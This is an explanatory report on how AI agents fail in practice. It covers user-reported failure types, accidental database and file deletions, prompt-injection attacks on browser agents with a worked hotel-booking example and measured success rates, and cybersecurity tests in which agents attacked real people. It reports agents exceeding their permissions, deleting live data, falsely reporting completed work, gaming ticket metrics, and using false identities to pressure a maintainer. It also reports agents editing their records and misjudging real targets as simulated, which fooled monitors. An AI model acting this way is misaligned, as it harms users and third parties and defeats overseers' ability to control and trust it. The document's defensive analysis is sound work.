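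The problem extends beyond safety. In a further test, the researchers replaced the danger with a spending cap or similar limit. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek broke it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning. When the user stated the limit, the agent still broke it in 61.0% of runs without reasoning and 38.5% with reasoning. The lecturer would therefore do better to put her €600 budget in the request than to leave it in an email from the travel office, but a limit on the card would be safer still.

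Zhou and colleagues built the websites and generated the rules themselves, and they ran each version of a task once per configuration. Two annotators agreed that an assistant shouldn't carry out the harmful versions as requested. This sets a standard for what an assistant should do, but doesn't measure how often a busy human assistant would notice the danger.

### What users report

Tests cover only the failures their designers thought of. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started instead from users' complaints. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They developed a list of failure types by reading posts and using an AI model to suggest types missing from the list. A model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367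 of the posts and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources (3 types) | 29.0% | The agent runs on without progress, spends far more than the job needs, or stops too early |
| Adherence (4 types) | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction, departs from an approved plan, makes an unsuitable plan or fails to adapt when circumstances change |
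| Misrepresentation (4 types) | 17.3% | It gives a false account of its actions, tools, sources or surroundings |
| Limits of autonomy (6 types) | 15.7% | It exceeds the task or its role, bypasses a safety control, gives helper agents too much power, or asks too little or too much |
| Social norms (4 types) | 6.8% | It flatters, gives in to the user against the evidence, or overrates its answers or its work |
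| Exposure of information (1 type) | 2.5% | It reveals data to someone who shouldn't have it |
| Deceptive optimisation (1 type) | 1.9% | It satisfies the measure of success without achieving the purpose |

The agents in the largest group often waste time and money without doing other damage. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In a typical adherence failure, an agent gets approval for a plan and then does something else. This can happen when an instruction such as "draft, do not send" drops out of the agent's reasoning after dozens of steps, according to Chen and colleagues' survey of computer-use agents.

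In one case of misrepresentation, the agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found one that it hadn't. In one of the autonomy failures, a user wanted advice on a document and the agent started rewriting it. Autonomy failures also include asking for permission unnecessarily, so an operator can't fix all of them by adding permission prompts.

The last two groups are small but can be serious. One agent answered a question with real customers' names and reservation times. Another agent's operator judged it by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

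These percentages are shares of complaints, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often agents fail. People are more likely to post when something unusual or infuriating has happened. Three programming communities supplied nearly three-quarters of the posts that reported a failure. The classifier was usually right when it labelled a post as reporting a failure, but in a check against human judgement it missed about a third of such posts.

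Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the failure types and reported whether they had experienced anything similar, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type. The ranking on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced each failure. Unaided recall was no better a guide to how common a failure was. Of the 16 people who rated over-positivity, 13 had experienced something like it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

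Participants tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. Bypassing a security control received one of the highest severity ratings, averaging 4.24 out of 5. Users may see no sign of a disabled security check, whereas flattery is visible in the agent's reply. Participants also rated false accounts of completed work, and consequential actions taken without asking, as severe and hard to notice.

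The survey measured people's expectations, not whether they would catch the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and, in most comparisons, easier to notice than people who hadn't. Those who had overlooked a failure would presumably have said they had never experienced it. For this reason, the true number of participants whose agent bypassed security could be higher than the 5 of 17 who reported it. An operator that relies on complaints will probably receive many about wasted time and too few about the failures that matter most.

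### Harmful steps in ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) briefly describes three cases inside the company in which an automated reviewer blocked an agent from taking a harmful step while doing assigned work.

In one case, when the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This would have let the intended readers see it, which was presumably the point of the upload, but it would also have made it available to everyone else. The choice of an internal drive had implied a limit on who should see the report, and the agent did not apply that limit when it chose another site.

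In another case, an agent in a long session tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs that run together on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic doesn't give the original request, so the purpose is less certain here. Stopping processes is a normal part of clearing up or restarting a system, so the agent most likely applied a routine step far too widely.

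The third task was to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The role would have let its holder read the bills, so a test of whether the task worked would have passed. But it would also have let the holder, or anyone who stole the login, change or delete everything else in the account. Excess privilege like this may do no harm for months, so nobody has an immediate reason to notice it.

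All of these cases could have happened without the agent having a goal of its own. In each, the proposed action went beyond what the job needed, and a supervisor would have had to compare the action's scope with the request. A supervisor who asked only whether the action helped with the task could have approved at least the report and the billing role. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, reflects the same problem. It checks for task success and harm together because an agent can complete a task and still cause harm.

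Anthropic chose the three examples for a product announcement and doesn't report how often such actions occur. It does report on real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. In 2.4% to 6.3% of these, depending on how the sessions handled approval, an AI grader identified a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Because the graded sessions had already been flagged, the share among ordinary sessions is probably much lower.

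### Accidental deletion

The best-known early accident happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from those used by live applications.

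In April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent one command to the hosting company Railway that deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

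The wrong guess did so much damage because the agent's access token, a kind of password for software, covered the whole account. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had found this long-lived token on a developer's machine and used it. If the token had worked only in the test environment, the same mistake couldn't have reached the live database.

Railway's system also deleted data immediately when the command came from software, although a person who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to software commands. Crane and Railway had reasons to blame each other, but they agree that a single command caused an immediate deletion, which makes this case unusually well documented. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because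 a model asked why it did something can give a plausible answer that isn't the real cause.

Similar accidents have happened outside software companies. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. These users had no reason to think that working with page numbers or video files was dangerous.

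Careful instructions don't always prevent such losses either. In September, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same case, explains that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that looked like copies but were links to the live files. While clearing up, the agent followed the links and deleted the live files. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the developer's version-control system, which could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files.

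This account relies on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online. According to the post, the agent had already completed ten related tasks without trouble. Ten successes are weak evidence of safety, and the eleventh task also differed because it involved the links. This time the agent immediately told the developer that it had broken something, but the files were already gone.

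## What goes wrong when an agent reads untrusted web pages and messages?

The agent that deleted those 48,000 files was not under attack, but an agent that reads web pages and email can be, because some of that text may come from people who want it to do something its user never asked for. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and companies have spent much of 2026 measuring how often it works.

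### Why a model can mistake content for instructions

The model reads the user's request and the results of every tool call as a single stream of text. Developers mark which parts come from the user and train the model to treat web pages and emails as information rather than instructions. But only training makes the model follow those marks. It has no partition between commands and data like the one in a well-written database program, which prevents a customer from deleting records by typing a command into the name field.

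An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. A booking page tells visitors to choose their dates before a room, and the conference organisers' email tells speakers to register by a deadline. The lecturer wants her agent to follow both. The model has to judge which instructions serve her request, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do. Models have become much better at judging this, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

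An injection does more damage through an agent than through a chatbot because the agent acts with the user's accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, gives the example of an agent that is summarising an inbox when it reads an email with hidden text requesting a month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds, the agent forwards them. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can read private data and act for the user, a combination that Meta's "Rule of Two" is meant to restrict.

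### How a hotel page could redirect the agent

Suppose the lecturer asks her agent to find a room near the conference, and somebody has planted a passage among the guest reviews on one hotel's page. The passage directs AI agents to a different booking site. The attempt might go like this:

1. The agent opens the hotel's page to read the prices.
2. The software adds the text of the page to the prompt, including the planted passage.
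3. The model chooses its next action. If it recognises the passage as somebody else's instruction, it goes on comparing prices and perhaps warns the lecturer.
4. If it doesn't, it opens the other site, which offers a plausible room for €540.
5. The agent enters her name, dates and card details, and reports that it has booked a hotel.

Nobody has broken into her computer or guessed a password. The agent is allowed to open booking sites and pay for a room, so a list of permitted actions wouldn't stop the payment. A spending limit wouldn't either, because the price is under her €600 budget. The trace would record the visit to the second site, but the agent's stated reason might be that the hotel takes its bookings there.

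Losing €540 is one of the milder outcomes. The same agent can read the lecturer's mailbox, so an attacker could just as easily plant text instructing it to send them emails from there.

### How agents weaken the barrier between sites

Browsers already protect people from malicious pages with a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one site's pages from reading or changing another site's content. If the lecturer has her bank open in one tab and a malicious page in the next, that page can't read her balance. The rule also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with adverts.

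An agent can get around this rule without breaking it. If it can read both pages and type into either, it can carry text between them, just as the lecturer could by copying and pasting. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested this in practice. In late January and early February 2026, they built harmless test pages and tried seven browser products on them.

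The agents in ChatGPT Atlas (in Agent Mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read frames from other sites and could type into pages when the user asked. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did neither, although Edge's agent read other open tabs from different sites without asking permission. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

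The researchers demonstrated the full attack on Atlas, getting the agent to pass one site's content to another. A page obtained content from a frame inside it, and a frame obtained content from the page around it. The second case is more worrying, because an advert may sit inside a page that contains private information. The other three products met the preconditions for the same attack, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them.

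The researchers weren't trying very hard to find a working injection, since they were studying what one could reach after it succeeded. In one check they told each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas obeyed, while the agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair objection to any claim about how likely the attack is, but it doesn't address the design problem that the barrier between sites in these products is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Browser code applies the same-origin policy the same way every time, whereas a model may refuse an instruction and later follow a reworded version.

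Information can also leak between sites through an agent's memory, without any injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank site that lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may have lost track of where the false number came from. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet all drew on past chats across tabs.

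The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On the project's website, which they updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer but more limited. These products change quickly, so the ranking may already be out of date. For example, Chrome's agent became able to type into pages during the study.

### How often attacks succeed

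Anthropic has published the most detailed public figures on browser agents. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which professional attackers prepared 129 web environments. Each contained a task and a page with an injection, and the attacker had ten attempts at each. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. The September card for Fable 5.1 repeats the test with 110 environments.

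The table shows results for models that reason before acting. "Auto mode" is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. It scans incoming content for injections and uses an automated reviewer to block dangerous actions.

| Model | Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
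| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

Opus 5 improved greatly on Opus 4.8, but the safeguards helped even more. With auto mode on, only one of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. A bigger or newer model isn't necessarily safer. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, did better than Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

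Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always scans for injections, so none of its customers would face the 31.5% rate. For a customer who turned auto mode off, the risk lies somewhere between that rate and those in the last column. The cards don't narrow it further, because they don't give browser results for scanning alone. The percentages also aren't rates per page visited, because Anthropic made sure that the agent always met an attack, whereas most web pages contain none.

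There is a further complication with Fable 5.1. When a separate filter suspects that a request involves dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 20 worked against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in this way. An operator who picks a model for its resistance to injection should therefore find out which other models may stand in for it. (Anthropic has since upgraded the model again, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.)

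Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, and the September browser test has this weakness. The attackers developed their injections against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then applied them to later models, so no attacker adapted them to the models in the table.

The coding tests in the same card show how much this can matter. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against the same model in the same scenarios was 90.93%. Scanning for injections reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21% and the weaker attacker's to 0.39%. Against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, the weaker attacker's success rate was 9.26% and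 the stronger attacker's was 56.87%.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test because that attacker was trained on the same scenarios used to test it. Real attackers don't usually know exactly what task an agent is doing, and repeated attempts may expose them. These are good reasons not to expect a 90% success rate on the open web. A low success rate, though, may reflect a weak attacker as much as a well-defended agent.

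Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares different companies' models. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios that cover coding, other tools and control of a computer's screen. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 without its special protections against injection. It was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The choice of model therefore affects the risk, though no benchmark score guarantees safety.

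### The test with no successful attacks

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test coding agents with browser access. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when an automated reviewer checked the model's actions, and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access and no reviewer.

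This result is very little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost all the attacks on their own. Without any safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The attacks had again been optimised against Opus 4.7. Attacks succeeded much more often against OpenAI's model without the reviewer, which appears to have prevented about two-thirds of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

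Both companies' models used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser products, so the 5.83% is not a rate for ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later in August, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. That attack targeted the coding agent, and one researcher's estimate for one attack is hard to compare with a rate across 72 scenarios, but it was reported less than three weeks after the announcement of no successes.

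### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attack that rarely works can still be worth trying many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). An operator who sees only the 99.5% figure might therefore underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

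Real attempts are usually not independent, so the formula tends to overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula comes close for ten attempts, predicting 38%, but it predicts 99% for 100. The model seems to resist in some situations however often the attacker tries, and to give way quickly in others. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it controlled a screen. Without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attackers had got through by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had still got through by then.

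If an attacker sends one email to 100 people who use the same agent, the outcomes may be even more closely linked. Perhaps none of the agents will obey the email, or most will. Even if such attacks succeed only 0.5% of the time on average, an operator with 100 such agents would have to prepare for many of them to fail at once.

Dependence also matters when a test finds no successful attacks. The rule behind the university's 300 trials puts the true rate below about 3/n after n independent trials with no successes. The Trajectory Labs test had 720 attempts, ten for each of 72 scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But if an agent that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the other nine attempts add no information, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

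The true figure probably lies between the two. In Anthropic's September test, the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 occurred in only 10 of the 110 environments. If the attempts had been independent, about 26 environments would have had at least one success. Attempts in the same environment evidently tend to have the same outcome, so an operator should treat 0.4% as too optimistic.

Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test, because the 72 scenarios weren't a random sample of future attacks and no calculation can correct for that.

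### Demonstrations on real products

Security researchers usually publish attacks that worked, without counting the attempts that failed. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes several such attacks by the security company Zenity, which tested ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. In each, the user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the agent came across planted instructions while doing it.

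In one case, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. Atlas went to the user's WhatsApp account, read the contact list and sent a fraudulent message to everyone on it. In another, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to an attacker's. A restriction prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but Atlas got Amazon's AI assistant to place the order instead.

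The user asked Claude in Chrome only for a summary of recent emails. The researchers were then able to copy the inbox, share the user's Google Drive files with an outside account, and take over Slack and X accounts by having the agent pass on verification codes from the mailbox.

Zenity told the companies about its findings in December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, and Anthropic classified it as "informative". SecurityWeek describes the problems as unpatched and says Atlas has no easy fix because the attack relies on the product's purpose of reading pages and acting on them across the user's accounts.

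Zenity sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results. The demonstrations also predate the July and September tests, and newer models and safeguards may well stop the same attacks. But the demonstrations are better evidence than the tests of what happens after an injection succeeds. They showed that one failure in a real browser gave access to the user's messages, files and other accounts, whereas a test environment records only a single failure.

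### Do defences hold up against an attacker who knows them?

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) studies attackers who adjust to a particular defence. The researchers put pop-ups on copies of ten well-known websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary security check, sign-in notice or permission request, and nothing on the screen showed where its button led. The attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission.

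The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and boxes.

That figure needs some care because the undefended agents fell for the original, unrevised pop-ups in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs, and most of the defences made little difference even to those. Adaptation mattered mainly for the few defences that had been working. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held the attack's success rate to 15.9% for the second kind of agent, but the rate rose to 80.6% once the attacker adapted to it.

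SnapGuard raised no alarms on harmless pages, but some other defences interrupted harmless tasks. DeAction, which checks each action against the user's request, raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the second kind of agent, and still let 74.1% of the adaptive attacks through. Another detector, which the researchers trained on their own attack pages, stopped every original attack but also flagged 76.7% of legitimate pop-ups. A user who gets that many false alarms will probably turn the detector off.

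The main agent used a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers reused the successful pages against two other open models. A frontier model with the protections of a commercial browser would probably do much better, so the 92% doesn't contradict Anthropic's results. The figure is more relevant to an operator who builds an agent on a small open model and buys a detector to protect it. That operator should ask whether anyone has tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

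### What would a watching user see?

A person who watches an agent sees the pages it opens, but may not see the text influencing it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that all the agents they tested read parts of a page that the user hadn't scrolled to, and that Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements hidden from view. A person can also miss an injection that is visible, since it might be one review among fifty.

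The user would have to notice the agent's behaviour instead, which is easier with some attacks than others. The table's middle column is a judgement about what would be visible, because none of the studies had a person watch the screen.

| Attack | What the user would probably see | Would a confirmation before payment or sending stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel page redirects the booking | A second booking site and a normal payment form | Yes, if it shows who will receive the money and she checks |
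| A newsletter sign-up leads to WhatsApp messages | WhatsApp opening for no obvious reason | It could stop the messages, but the agent has already read the contacts |
| The agent places an Amazon order | A basket and an unfamiliar address | Only if it covers every way of placing an order |
| An email summary leaks the inbox | Probably just the summary | Probably not, because the copying happens in the background |
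| A pop-up asks the agent to sign in | A routine sign-in notice | No, it would have to come before the agent enters a password |
| The agent remembers a false phone number | A normal answer, perhaps weeks later | No |

Asking the user to confirm works best when the attacker needs one conspicuous action, such as a payment to a stranger. In the Washington study, several of the researchers' simple attacks failed because the agent asked the user to confirm before acting. But the study also cites earlier research on browser warnings, which found that people often failed to notice or act on them and became less careful when they received too many requests.

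A confirmation can also be misleading. If the agent writes it after being misled by an injection, the lecturer may read "Pay €540 for your Lisbon hotel" and have no reason to refuse. The software should instead take the web address, payee and amount directly from the payment page, so that an injection can't change them by misleading the model. The lecturer would still need to know which address to expect.

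The problem in the Amazon case was different, because the restriction applied to a button when the user's money needed protecting. A check by the bank or card company would have covered the order however the agent placed it. Similarly, requiring confirmation before the agent sends an email doesn't stop it from typing private text into a web form, and the page may send that text on without another click.

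Reading is the hardest part to protect with confirmations, because an agent reads constantly and each page looks harmless by itself. The lecturer could approve every page her agent opens, but that would save her little work over finding the hotel herself. A more practical approach would be to let the agent compare hotels in a browser where none of her accounts are signed in, then open the chosen hotel's site and pay there herself. A planted review could still steer her towards a bad hotel, but it couldn't make the agent use her mailbox or her card.

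## What happens when an agent with open internet access exceeds its task?

An agent can act against strangers even when no planted text has misled it. In summer 2026, two organisations disclosed that agents had attacked real people and companies during security tests, although nobody had told the agents to go beyond the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had deliberately given its agents open internet access. Anthropic had told its agents they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. AISI noticed after about three days, and Anthropic took months.

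Both were running capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. An agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents were therefore meant to attack, but only within the simulated network.

### False identities and a maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places these in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

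These counts are a poor basis for estimating how often an agent will exceed its task. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and messages that earlier agents had left online.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide whether to accept them, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

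The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system by an unusual route. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

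Containment was quick, but the activity had already gone on for up to three days. The alert came from how the agent connected to the internet, not from its deception of a maintainer, so an agent that used the same false identities over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI had no monitoring built for the evaluation itself. Such monitoring could have compared each action with the task's scope and blocked any that exceeded it, or alerted someone during the run.

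### Three incidents in Anthropic's records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

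The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved only six of these runs, the earliest in April. In all six, the model was running in or interacting with an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The low count doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are safer than AISI's, because Anthropic doesn't report in how many of the 141,006 runs the model actually got online.

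Each incident involved a different model, and the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In four runs it took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

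Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library that programmers install software from. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, and never reconsidered. When it needed a phone number to register an email address, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

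The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without being told to.

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since only the newest of the three stopped. But in its September follow-up, researchers restarted that research model from different points in the record and it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

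### Who noticed?

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. The software library's automated security had removed the malicious package, but this didn't alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open internet connection. A complaint from a victim would have helped them discover it, but even a victim that detected an intrusion had no reason to connect it with a test at an AI company.

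Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the incident in those runs about seven months after it happened, in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR.

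Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but it depends partly on how well one AI model recognises misconduct by others.

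The runs in the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. A person watching live would have had hours to stop each agent, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in July and August.

### Can a supervisor trust the agent's explanation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misconduct by the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

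Researchers ran several experiments that changed what Mythos 5 was shown. In one, they showed other copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questioning, it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

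Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Recklessness is a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they had done. The agent in AISI's test, however, edited its past activity to look harmless.

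In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the July test in simulation and reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its human targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

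This makes the trace less useful to a supervisor than it may seem. A reviewer who reads "these people are part of the simulation" may stop worrying, even though the sentence is itself a warning sign. Anthropic found that an automated monitor that read models' reasoning after the event would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

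### What caused the incidents?

The two disclosures have five conditions in common, though not always in the same form.

| Condition | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose, so that agents could download tools | Open by mistake |
| Safeguards against hacking | Switched off | Switched off |
| Task | Hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible within the rules | Sometimes the agent couldn't reach its simulated target |
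| Limits | The prompt named targets and some forbidden systems, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet | The prompt denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look |
| Review | General monitoring raised an alert after about three days | Mostly samples checked afterwards; the incidents remained unnoticed for up to seven months |

Open internet access was the only essential condition, because an agent in a sealed environment couldn't have contacted the maintainer or the companies. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment, but AISI's and Anthropic's didn't have to. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

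Switching off the safeguards made sense because the tests measured what the underlying models could do, but it left much depending on the remaining precautions. Anthropic later concluded that the filters on its publicly available Fable 5 model would have stopped all three incidents disclosed in July. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

Difficult or broken tasks probably made the problem worse by giving agents a reason to look for other ways to complete them. But such tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents exceeded the task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

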